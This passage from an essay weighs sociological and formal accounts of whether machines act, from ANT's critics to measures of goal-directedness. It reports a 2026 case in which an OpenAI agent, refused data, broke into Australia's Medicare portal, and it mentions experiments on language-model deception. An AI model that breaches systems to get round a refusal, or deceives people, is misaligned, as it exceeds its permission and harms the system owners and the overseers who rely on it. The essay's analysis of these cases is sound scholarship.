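Collins had meanwhile worked out, with the philosopher Martin Kusch, why some human activities are so easy to hand over to things. In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), they distinguish an action from the behaviour, or bodily movements, used to carry it out. In what they call mimeomorphic actions, such as a soldier's salute, people try to repeat the same behaviour every time or do not care about the variations. A machine that reproduces the behaviour can therefore stand in for the person.

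Other actions are polymorphic, meaning the right behaviour varies with the social situation. For example, someone who greets a colleague with the same words in the same tone every morning soon seems to be mocking them, and a greeting that suits a wedding would be cruel at a funeral. To get such actions right, a person has to know how other people will take them, and Collins and Kusch thought people learn this only by living in a society.

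The distinction explains much of the appeal of Latour's door example. Closing a door is a mimeomorphic action, so a spring can replace a porter, and the same vocabulary seems to fit both. A spring could not have replaced a porter whose job was to turn away troublemakers and comfort the bereaved. The thermostat and the planner also take over mimeomorphic work, though the planner's work includes a lot of arithmetic.

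The AI agent's letter to the landlord is a harder case for Collins and Kusch. A good letter about draughty windows depends on whether the tenant is behind with the rent, whether tenant and landlord have quarrelled before, and how firm the tenant can be without giving offence. Writing one is a clear example of polymorphic action, yet language models can now do it passably.

In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), Collins was impressed by how well language models handle language, but argued that learning from the internet is not the same as growing up among people, which gives humans the foundations of their moral understanding. Companies socialise the models afterwards, by training them to fit accepted standards. Collins attributed the models' tendency to produce fabrications as fluently as facts to this reversed order. He also feared that people might adjust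 to the models instead of the other way round. But he did not think the barrier was permanent. If machines came to understand speech and recognise objects well enough, he wrote, they might acquire the equivalent of a first upbringing.

### A bacterium acts and a language model does not

The most demanding standard for agency comes from a tradition in biology and philosophy that explains the mind by starting with the living body. Barandiaran and other colleagues set out three conditions for agency in 2009, and *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies them to language models.

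On this account, a system must meet three conditions to be an agent. It must be an individual that produces, or at least sustains, itself and so marks itself off from its surroundings. It must have its own norms, so that things are good or bad for it because of how it keeps itself going. It must also be the source of its interactions with the environment, a condition called interactional asymmetry. A nurse's care is good for a patient by the patient's own norms, but the nurse is the one acting.

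A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds its parts and the membrane around them. Because it has to keep doing this, sugar is good for it and certain poisons are bad, and it changes its movements accordingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia's summary ties the 2009 definition to metabolism, but Barandiaran and Almendros also allow habits as a basis. Habits can form a network that sustains itself, and people act to preserve the identity their habits make up, for instance when a philosopher struggles to get a paper right.

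A language model fails the first condition because other people build and maintain it, and nothing it produces changes it. It is even hard to say whether the individual would be the input text, the mathematical operations, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever the text is about. The model fails the second condition because its makers chose the measure of error that guided its training, and no mistake threatens its survival. As evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros note that models can often find errors in their own output when asked, but otherwise carry on past them. This evidence has weakened now that developers train models to check their reasoning before answering, but checking does not make a model's survival depend on being right.

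The result on interactional asymmetry is mixed. A model by itself only responds to its input. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to carry out his plans. A harness that stores notes and feeds the model's output back to it serves a similar purpose, and they accept that such a system comes closer to being the source of its actions because it can change the input it responds to. The tenant's agent would therefore satisfy this condition better than a chatbot does, but it would come no closer to satisfying the other two.

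They criticise writers who dismiss language models as mere statistics. They estimate that GPT-3 needs about 350 trillion arithmetic operations for a text of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A person who took ten seconds over each operation and worked forty hours a week would need around 500 million years. They doubt that intuitions about Searle's Chinese Room still hold at this scale. They call the model an "interlocutor automaton" and use "task" for work that a machine performs as an operation and a person performs as an action.

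They also think that working with a language model can shape a person's intentions more than earlier tools did by extending what the person could already do. This is close to Latour's view of tools. Their political concerns are closer to Hornborg's. They point to the underpaid workers who clean up a model's output and the few companies that can afford to train one, and they warn that language automata can remove people from positions where they could disobey. Their denial of agency serves Hornborg's political purpose, but their warnings don't depend on that denial. If an employer replaces a clerk who might refuse an order with software that will not, the employer gains the same power whether or not the software counts as an agent.

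### What the planner does to these lines

The heating planner meets Pickering's criterion as he worded it, apart from the word "humans". At 16:00 it contains a description of a house at 20 °C at 21:00, a state that does not exist yet, and it picks the steps that will bring it about. The thermostat contains no such description. A defender of the criterion could stress that humans construct their own goals, whereas the tenant and the programmer constructed the planner's. But nobody gave the AI agent the goal of getting the windows fixed. If the agent has goals at all, it derived this one from an instruction to cut the bill, much as an employee works out what his manager's request requires.

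The other critics would sort the same cases differently.

| What acting requires | Bacterium | Dog | Planner | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals about future states (Pickering) | No | Unclear | Yes, but other people set them | Apparently, including some that nobody set |
| Being alive (Hornborg) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Understanding from life in a society (Collins and Kusch) | No | No | No | Only second-hand, from text |
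| Sustaining itself by its own norms (Barandiaran and Almendros) | Yes | Yes | No | No |

As long as no machine pursued goals, these critics could agree that machines were not actors without agreeing on what makes something an actor. Those who used the pursuit of goals as their criterion now have to count some machines as actors or add a condition that excludes them.

Moving the line means accepting that some machines act. This keeps the asymmetry, because the scallops, the thermostat and the walls of the house remain outside. It gives up the claim that only humans have goals, which Pickering stated as an observation and could revise. But whether a machine counts as an actor then depends on what goes on inside it, which the companies that built it know most about. This brings back the authority that Collins and Yearley wanted to keep at a distance. The threshold may also be embarrassingly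 low, since a few dozen lines of code that schedule a heater would count as an actor and a bacterium would not.

Requiring social membership for action excludes machines for now, but it also excludes dogs and newborn babies. A dog that fetches its lead is surely doing something. The requirement also makes acting depend on a system's history. If a person and a language model write the same letter to a landlord, by this criterion only the person has acted, even though the landlord cannot tell the difference. Collins can answer that the difference will show over time, for example in what the model makes up. Better models could refute that prediction, and he has allowed that they might.

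Those who require a living body for action can draw a firmer line. They must say that a bacterium acts when it swims towards sugar, while a system that researches a stranger and invents people to win his trust only operates. Barandiaran and Almendros can accept this, because they describe what the machine does as a "task" and the machine as an "automaton". But a thermostat is an automaton too, so they need further terms for what the deceptive system can do and the thermostat cannot. Machines may also come to meet the condition. If a program had to earn the rent for its own server and stopped running when it failed, some things would be bad for it, and it would have to regulate its dealings in order to continue. The obvious reply is that the program's owner imposed the rent, whereas a bacterium's needs follow from how it makes itself. That reply depends entirely on self-production, and it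 is not clear why making one's own parts should matter so much to whether one acts.

The condition that suits Malm's purposes best is that an actor must be answerable for what it does, able to give reasons and bear the consequences. This picks out the people who can pay for damage or go to prison. An AI agent can already give reasons when the landlord asks for them, but it has no money to lose. However, answerability is too strict a condition on action, because a toddler who throws a cup has acted without being answerable for it.

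## Agency as something people ascribe, and who then answers for it

*Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) argues that agency is a status people grant, and that something has it when others hold it answerable for what it does. Being a football referee is a similar status. A man is a referee because a league appointed him, and examining him would not reveal that he is one. ANT's critics disagree about which property makes something an actor, but on this view they are all mistaken to look for one.

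Timaite and Castelle mainly criticize the claim that AI systems have "increasing agency". Alan Chan and colleagues used the idea in a 2023 paper about the harms such systems might cause. Timaite and Castelle complain that the paper avoids defining agency directly and instead describes it through a mix of properties that a system can have to varying degrees. Later papers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the same approach, and OpenAI's paper replaced "agency" with "agenticness", a property that might benefit society.

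The linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn objected in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". She wanted researchers to study how people in a particular time and place understand who acts. Some languages make this easy to observe because their grammar can show whom a speaker presents as the doer. In English, "the boy" takes the same form in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell", but languages with ergative marking, such as Samoan, can mark him differently when he acts on something else. But grammar is an uncertain guide to who is answerable. English speakers say that the wind broke a window without holding the wind responsible.

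### What computer scientists left out

Timaite and Castelle take their own account of agency from the linguistic anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who describe it along two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, composing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers how others praise or blame the behaviour, and how they recognise rights and duties to act in certain ways and to give reasons. The heating planner controls the heating and composes a schedule, but it forecasts temperatures, not people's reactions. The AI agent that writes to the landlord needs at least some idea of how he will take the letter, but if he finds it rude, he will complain to the tenant.

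To see how AI researchers had used the word, Timaite and Castelle searched Google Scholar, followed citations backwards and forwards, and chose a few typical definitions. They compared six from the 1990s, when researchers hoped software agents would help people cope with the amount of information on the new World Wide Web. All six include control and composition. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's, from 1994, also includes anticipation and some form of accountability, because he expected an agent to return a favour. None mentions praise or blame.

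Timaite and Castelle chose which definitions to compare, so the comparison can't establish how common the omission was. Leaving out accountability is also an omission only if it belongs to the concept of agency, which is the point in dispute. The researchers who wrote the definitions had a practical reason to ignore it, since they were trying to build programs that worked in a changing environment. Some of them knew that agency could instead be treated as something people ascribe. In a 1997 introduction to software agents, Jeffrey Bradshaw observed that one person's intelligent agent may be another's dumb one, but reported that many of his colleagues found a list of properties more acceptable.

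The criticism has more force against recent experiments on whether language models deceive people. In some of them, the researcher's prompt gives the model an objective that requires deception, in words like "You want to achieve X". Timaite and Castelle, drawing on Summerfield and colleagues, argue that such a researcher has already treated the model as obliged to follow instructions and able to foresee other people's reactions, so the deception that follows is no surprise. They compare these researchers to the witch-doctors of the Azande, who used divination to find the hidden culprit behind a misfortune. The comparison would not apply to an experiment in which a model deceives someone without being given such an objective.

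Prompts matter because a language model's behaviour depends partly on what people tell it that it is. Telling a model that it is a loyal assistant may well change what it writes, whereas a thermostat works the same way whatever people call it. Castelle's *Is Language Social Action?* (2026) discusses "Smallville", a simulated town that Park and colleagues populated with characters run by ChatGPT. Each character began with a paragraph describing its identity, and everything it did afterwards came from text the model generated. Castelle contrasts this with older simulations, whose agents chose from a short list of moves, such as whether to cooperate or to change neighbourhood.

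### Who gains when a machine counts as an actor

The sociologist Monica Casper argued in a 1994 article about what makes a fetus an agent that ANT left the categories "human" and "nonhuman" unexamined, and that attributing agency to nonhumans could deflect attention from human power and accountability. Anyone who describes a fetus as acting for itself, for example, also takes a position on the pregnant woman's claims. Hornborg feared something similar about machines, but he concluded that artifacts have no agency, while Casper asked who attributes agency and what effect that has.

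Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber argued in 2016 that a weapon's autonomy is an effect of how people talk and of the practical arrangements that join or separate humans and machines, rather than a capacity inside the weapon. Suppose that a missile picks out a vehicle without anyone approving the target. Engineers wrote the description that the vehicle matched, and an officer decided to launch where such vehicles might be. Calling the missile autonomous draws a line between it and those people. Suchman and Weber still thought that researchers should spell out how people and machines differ.

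Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski developed the idea into a research programme in a 2024 article in *Sociological Theory*. They asked how people tell agents from non-agents, and under what conditions people start to treat an AI system as an agent that can be held accountable, leaving aside what agency "really" is. They call granting this status social licensing. The power to grant it is unequal, since "not all entities can grant agency".

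In a companion experiment, Anicker and Flaßhoff had people talk with ChatGPT and then fill in a questionnaire. The chatbot seemed like an agent to some and not to others. Timaite and Castelle take this as support for their view, since everyone talked with the same kind of program. But people can also disagree about ordinary properties, as when two surveyors differ on whether a bridge is safe and one of them is wrong. A questionnaire also records what people are willing to say about a chatbot, which may differ from what they would do if it cost them money.

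Observing people at work avoids part of this difficulty. *Reassembling Agency* draws on more than a decade of fieldwork in the biosciences to describe "agencing", Francis Lee's term for the work scientists do in deciding how much to leave to machines. Researchers who study how a few animals regrow limbs examine each one closely and worry that algorithms will distort their data. In a laboratory that processes huge numbers of samples, nobody can know each sample, so the staff rely on algorithms to remove noise. When a laboratory imports an algorithm, it also imports choices that other people made. Lee's scientists thus give machines a role through how they arrange the work, regardless of how they would answer a questionnaire.

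Timaite and Castelle want public authorities to do this licensing deliberately. Their example is California, which has granted and withdrawn permission for driverless cars to operate, within set limits and alongside insurance rules. They oppose making AI agents legal persons because a company could then avoid liability by blaming its product, which they call "agency washing". They predict that talk of AI agency will make sense only when people or the law consistently hold such systems accountable.

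### The Medicare portal

Australia had to deal with this question in 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI had assigned the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal capability evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

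OpenAI later told the agency responsible, Services Australia, that the model had found a way to run instructions on the server through the public page, without a password. The model read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and the incident "very serious".

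The delay angered the government more than the damage did. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing past runs. It had started the review after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It took another 30 days to tell anyone in Australia. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September it emailed an address where the public can report security flaws, and staff at Services Australia did not look at the email for almost 36 hours. Communication within the government was also slow. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

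On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. The chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), Kwon said that the breach should not have happened and that the company's response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI now monitored its models in real time during tests, with an alarm that went off if one of them used the internet in an unexpected way. He said this had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48 hours.

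### Who counted as the actor

Nearly everyone who described the breach made the agent the subject of the sentence. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*), and Marles said that it had "scaled the fence". OpenAI said that "our models took actions we did not intend" (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026), which attributes the actions to the models and mentions the company only as not having intended them.

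However, everyone looked to people to answer for the breach. Albanese complained to Altman. OpenAI apologised and sent Kwon to the committee, and no member of parliament proposed to question the model. In Enfield and Kockelman's terms, the government and the company both ascribed flexibility to the agent and accountability to OpenAI. This does not fit neatly with the view that agency means little without accountability, since people seemed to separate the two easily. Describing the agent as defiant also did not protect OpenAI from blame, although Casper's argument might suggest that it would.

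OpenAI has still avoided legal consequences so far. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law and that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Marles had raised the question of intent in September, when he said a taskforce would examine what it means to gain unauthorised access "albeit in an unintended way", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). Laws against hacking generally assume that the hacker intends to get in. Nobody at OpenAI did, so the company did not need to persuade anyone that its agent was to blame.

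The ordinary view of action might have settled who broke into the portal. Davidson argued that a man who flips a light switch, and so alerts a burglar he does not know is there, has alerted the burglar unintentionally. By the same reasoning, whoever started the evaluation unintentionally broke into the portal by starting it. The reasoning fits less well here, because a switch and a bulb do the same thing every time, whereas nobody had laid out the agent's route into the server. It would also leave open how much that person was to blame.

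Ministers took another approach in November, when the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". Latour used the loaded gun to argue that a person and a thing act together, but Burke used it to place the duty on whoever has the thing in their care. Burke compared the agent to a dangerous object, whereas Albanese had spoken of it almost as a stubborn trespasser. Timaite and Castelle would predict this kind of variation, since each description suited its purpose.

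One recommendation is that the Australian government consider a new criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. Citing the BBC, Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that the offence would apply when a company's AI model engages in harmful activities and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The proposal therefore attributes the harmful activity to the model but makes the company criminally liable. The government also plans a regulator that can evaluate models independently and impose penalties. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the review recommended that ministers "consider" compulsory reporting of incidents within a fixed time, and the government did not publish its findings. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje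 dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out that until such a rule exists, companies decide whether to disclose a breach. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee that they would welcome a legal duty. At the start of December the government still expected to introduce its AI legislation in 2027.

Like the social licensing that Timaite and Castelle proposed, these plans would have a public authority, not the company, set the terms on which agents operate. But a licence like California's gives permission in advance and can be withdrawn, while an offence of failing to prevent harm applies only once something has gone wrong. This difference matters for an agent that a company runs internally, as in June, because the company would not have needed a permit to sell it.

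### What did not wait for anyone's ascription

The Medicare case is also the best example of what the ascription view has trouble explaining. For 54 days nobody ascribed anything to the agent's conduct, because nobody had noticed it. Yet when the agent was refused the data, it found another way to it, where a different system might have reported that the figures were unavailable and stopped. That difference existed on 19 June, before anyone had noticed the conduct, and Kwon's alarms would be pointless without it. The criticism of deception experiments does not help the ascription view much here, since by every public account the task was to look up health spending, and no one is reported to have told the agent to break in.

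Timaite and Castelle could reply that the agent displayed flexibility that morning, and that whether it was also an agent depends on how people later held it to account. This reply is consistent, but it concedes a good deal, because Enfield defines flexibility as a set of capacities, and a system can have a capacity before anyone judges it. One can also compare systems by how often they find a way round a refusal. Ahearn's warning against measuring agency then applies only to the status of agent. Someone who writes about "increasing agency" to mean that newer systems overcome more obstacles is using a confusing word for a claim that evidence could confirm or refute.

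They could add that somebody has to interpret a log before anything in it counts as a refusal or a way round one. OpenAI's staff did this when they classed the run as "misaligned", much as Callon and Latour's coroner decides whether a death was an accident. The staff could have been wrong about what the agent was after, but hardly about the test file, which was on the server whether or not anyone had read the log. Some computer scientists accept that agency is relative to an observer and still define it precisely enough to test, so the question is not left to politicians and spokesmen.

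Liability, by contrast, does depend on ascription. If Australia passes the planned offence, a company whose agent does in 2028 what this one did in 2026 might be committing a crime, even if the agent is no different. Legislators can put the duty on the developer, the firm that uses the system, or both, and they cannot settle that choice by studying the system. There is a practical reason to start with the developer. Timaite and Castelle point out that current models do not keep learning from their interactions, so blaming one accomplishes nothing. OpenAI, however, could add alarms after June, and it can retrain its models.

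Even so, whoever assigns liability will need to know what the system can do. A court deciding whether a company took "reasonable steps" would ask what the company could have expected of its agent, and so how earlier versions had behaved when a website refused them access. The June breach would look like an accident if those versions had usually stopped, but if they had often looked for a way in, it would be hard to excuse running such an agent without its usual safeguards and with access to the open internet.

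## Goal-directedness as a property that can be tested and graded

A court would need a way to compare systems by their behaviour to judge what a company could have expected of its agent. Engineers had a scheme for this long before ANT. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a short article that describes animals and machines in the same terms. Callon later wanted one vocabulary for people and things too, but the 1943 vocabulary included grades of behaviour.

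The scheme considers only how a thing changes in relation to its surroundings, not what is inside it. Behaviour is passive if its energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone, and active otherwise. Active behaviour may be random or directed at a goal. Goal-directed behaviour may involve feedback, meaning that the remaining distance from the goal guides what the thing does next. A target-seeking torpedo uses feedback all the way, whereas a snake striking at a frog cannot correct the strike once it has begun. The highest grade adds prediction. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, and a person throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both.

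By this scheme the walls of the tenant's house are passive, the thermostat uses feedback and the planner predicts. The planner does not quite fit, because Rosenblueth and his colleagues treated prediction as an advanced kind of feedback, whereas the planner sets the whole evening's schedule at 16:00 and then carries it out without checking the thermometer. In that respect it resembles the snake. Engineers usually have such a device replan at every step, a method called model predictive control.

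The scheme assumes that an observer can recognise a goal. In most later work, researchers try either to explain that judgment or to replace it with a calculation.

### The intentional stance

Dennett made the observer's judgment part of his theory. He distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and the thing's composition. The design stance uses what somebody built the thing to do, which is how most people predict that an alarm clock will ring. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what such an agent would do.

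The intentional stance is not worth taking toward a falling stone. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that someone who says the stone "wants" to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. The stance is much more useful for the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can choose strong moves without searching ahead, so it is purely reactive. A mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal.

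Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artifact that can sustain the intentional stance. It can be described by its rule, "if it is too cold, start heating", or by a goal, "keep the temperature near the setting", and neither description is much shorter than the other. In *True Believers*, Dennett noted that the same thermostat could control a boiler or a swimming pool, so its "belief" that the room is cold is hardly about a room at all. If it had several ways to detect cold and several ways to respond, it would fit fewer situations, and its states would be more definitely about the house. He concluded that thermostats and people differ by degrees, with no point at which real belief begins.

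In 2002 the German sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer introduced degrees of agency into the debate over ANT. They distinguished causing a change, being able to do otherwise, and behaving in a way that people explain by intentions. Latour's actants all cause changes, but far fewer of them could have done otherwise.

To say that a machine "could have done otherwise", one has to specify what would have been different. The thermostat always switches the heating on at 19.5 °C, and the planner always produces the same schedule from the same tariff, temperature and model of the house. The planner could have done otherwise only in the sense that a new tariff would have changed its schedule. The formal proposals of the last decade specify the change in different ways.

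### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They compared two kinds of explanation for the same sequence of moves. A "device" explanation is a table that assigns a response to each situation. An "agent" explanation names a goal and supposes that the system usually, though not always, takes the best available step towards it. Starting from even odds, they applied Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of evidence:

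$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{moves}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of the observed moves under the agent explanations, averaged over possible goals, and $M_d$ is their probability under the device explanations, averaged over possible tables.

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was almost a thousand times more probable than the device explanation. The agent explanation was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. When the triangle ran in circles or turned at every wall, the device explanation was more probable. A simple rule accounts for the wall-follower's path better than a desire to avoid walls, though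 an observer might describe it that way. Neither explanation fitted random movement well, and the calculated probability of a device was 92 per cent.

The result depends on which goals the observer includes. In one trial the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The calculation classed it as a device until Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that change goals. They accept this dependence and call their definition of agency relative.

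Whether a goal or a device better explains a system's behaviour also depends on how much of that behaviour one has seen. If the heating planner turns the heat on from 16:00 to 17:00 and from 20:00 to 21:00 on a single evening, a mechanical timer explains the schedule as well as a goal does. If the electricity company moved the expensive hours every day for a month, the timer would need a new setting each day, while the goal of a comfortable evening at the lowest price would explain every schedule. The thermostat's rule would also cover the whole month, so the device explanation would still be a good one for the thermostat.

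Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, raised two objections. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already so short that no goal could shorten it. And a calculation that looks only at what a system actually does may give the wrong answer because of luck. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is perfect for reducing the flow of water, but nobody would call it an agent.

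### How hard the goal was to reach by chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, produced a score instead of a choice between two categories. They start with a candidate goal and ask how much better one can predict a system by supposing that it pursues the goal than by guessing at random. They call the score maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

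The symbols have these meanings:

- $U$ is the utility function, which expresses the candidate goal by giving each outcome a number.
- $\pi$ is the system's policy, meaning how likely it is to take each option in each situation.
- $D$ is one of its decisions, and the sum runs over all of them.
- $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is whatever the decision can depend on, such as a thermometer reading.
- $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options, so $1/|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the chance of guessing right at random.
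- $\Pi_U$ is a set of model policies. For each level of success that is possible at the goal, it contains the most random behaviour that achieves that level. It therefore includes clumsy pursuers of the goal as well as expert ones.
- $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over what the system really does, and $\max$ picks the model policy that predicts it best.

In one example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves one way. If it goes towards the cheese eight times in ten, the best model also gives that move a probability of 0.8. The natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the mouse's actual move averages −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss. The goal-directedness score is the difference, 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, the natural logarithm of 2.

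MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score lies between zero and the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision. For a day of 24 hourly on/off choices, the maximum is 24 × ln 2, or about 16.6 nats. A system reaches the maximum if its policy is the only optimal one for the chosen goal. The thermostat and the planner have the same maximum, and each can reach it for some goal, so a high score alone may not distinguish them.

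Their evening from 16:00 to 21:00 shows how this happens. Its 20 quarter-hour choices give 1,048,576 possible schedules, which caps the score at 13.9 nats. Suppose each schedule either meets a goal or misses it. If $N$ of the $M$ possible schedules meet the goal, the best model spreads its probability evenly over those $N$, and a device that always succeeds scores $\ln(M/N)$. The score therefore measures how unlikely the success would have been by chance. Counting the schedules gives the following results.

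| Goal used for scoring | Thermostat | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the house between 19.5 and 20.5 °C | 2.8 | 0.06 |
| Keep it between 19 and 21 °C, end at 20 °C or more, and spend at most 2 | 0.000001 | 13.9 |
| Reproduce the exact temperatures that this device produced | 13.9 | 13.9 |

About one schedule in sixteen keeps the house between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, so the thermostat gets a modest score for doing so. Only one schedule meets the planner's goal of using all eight cheap quarter-hours and no expensive ones. The planner finds that schedule, and is very unlikely to have done so by accident. Failures get small scores because, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, the formula can score a system that reliably works against a goal as highly as one that reliably pursues it. They suggest that one could make such scores negative.

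When a system's goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a range of possible goals and report the highest score. A wide enough range will include goals tailored to the system's behavior, like the one in the bottom row, which nobody would seriously propose. They guard against this by allowing researchers to leave the system's own actions out of the goal, since any system that follows a fixed rule scores perfectly at doing whatever it does. That precaution fails in the heating example because the temperatures reveal each time the heating turns on or off. Researchers would also have to rule out goals that are too complicated, which MacDermott and colleagues mention as an alternative.

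Computer experiments by MacDermott and colleagues also show the effect of easy goals. Their simulated agent had to reach the corner of a small grid while avoiding a cliff. As they extended the target from one square to three, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. When they searched for a goal instead of fixing one, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so a goal restricted to those squares described its behavior better than the goal they had given it.

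They also prove that observing behaviour may not be enough to tell means from ends. The planner's choices affect the bill only through the pattern of electricity use, so it must score at least as high for goal-directedness towards that pattern as towards the bill. The tenant may know that the planner's program mentions money, but she could not learn this from the score.

A timer that could replace the planner on a single evening would also score 13.9 on the planner's goal. Telling the two apart requires changing the tariff, or something else in the house, and observing how each responds.

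### Reversing the wiring

Kenton and colleagues use such changes to define agency. They propose that an agent is a system that would change how it chooses if its actions had different effects. A company that sets a price to maximise its profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock in the pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

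Kenton and colleagues illustrate their definition of an agent with a mouse standing on ice in the middle of three squares. It slides in the direction it chose three times in four and the opposite way otherwise, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten, so the mouse should choose right. If the ice changed so that the mouse usually slid the opposite way, it should choose left. The researchers represent how the ice behaves and where the cheese usually is as separate variables that an experimenter can change. They count the mouse's choice as a decision if changing one of these variables changes the rule by which it chooses, and does so because of where the choice leads. Under certain assumptions, their algorithms would find the agents in a system from a series of these experiments.

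Their test for a thermostat is to alter the heater so that it cools the room. In the tenant's house, suppose the heater now removes as much heat as it used to add, so the temperature falls by two and a third degrees an hour whenever it is on. The thermostat switches it on at 16:45, when the house reaches 19.5 °C, and keeps it on because the house is getting colder. By 21:00 the temperature is about 9.6 °C. On this definition the thermostat is not an agent.

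The planner, as described so far, does not detect the change either. It follows the schedule it made at 16:00, and the house is at 13.3 °C by 21:00. It does better than the thermostat only because its schedule happens to keep the device on for fewer hours. A learning planner, with the extra routine that Hayles's criteria would require, would measure after a quarter of an hour that the house had cooled when it should have warmed. It would correct its model and leave the device off. The house would still cool to about 16 °C, since the planner has no working heater, but this planner would have changed its actions because their effects had changed.

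The planner that does not learn is a borderline case under the definition. Kenton and colleagues ask what a system would do if it were aware of the change. Somebody could make the planner "aware" by correcting the number in its model that represents the heater's effect, and it would then produce a different schedule. The thermostat has no such number, so somebody would have to rewrite its rule, which means choosing the new behaviour for it. This is a real difference between the two devices, even if neither of them learns.

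Trained systems raise a similar problem. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for good results, and the program's policy is usually fixed when training ends. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but, in general, not the resulting policy. The model inside the tenant's AI agent is also fixed, but the harness keeps adding new results to its input, so the agent could read that the house had cooled and respond the same evening. This means the definition has to apply to the model and harness together.

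MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, criticise that paper's definition of an agent. It requires someone to label which variables are facts about how the world works, but the theory provides no method for doing so. They show that the algorithm finds an agent in one diagram of the mouse example but not in another that represents the same causes. The definition also classifies a system as either an agent or not, whereas they want to measure degrees. They concede that their own score applies only to the conditions under which the system was tested. Almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different opening move takes them into different surroundings. They suggest that computing the score after deliberately changing the world, in the way Kenton and colleagues propose, might distinguish true goals from ones that merely fit the system's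 behaviour.

### Whether the engineer is part of the system

A tenant whose thermostat had reversed wiring would soon call an engineer, who would swap the wires back or change the rule. If the system includes the engineer, it adapts. Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence and say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They consider it an important insight that simple devices get much of their goal-directedness from the people or processes that make them.

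Their answer is reasonable, but it implies that almost any object somebody maintains belongs to an agent of this kind, including a hinge that the caretaker oils. One can still find out where the adaptation comes from by removing the parts one at a time. Without the engineer, the thermostat goes on cooling the house, while the learning planner corrects itself in a quarter of an hour.

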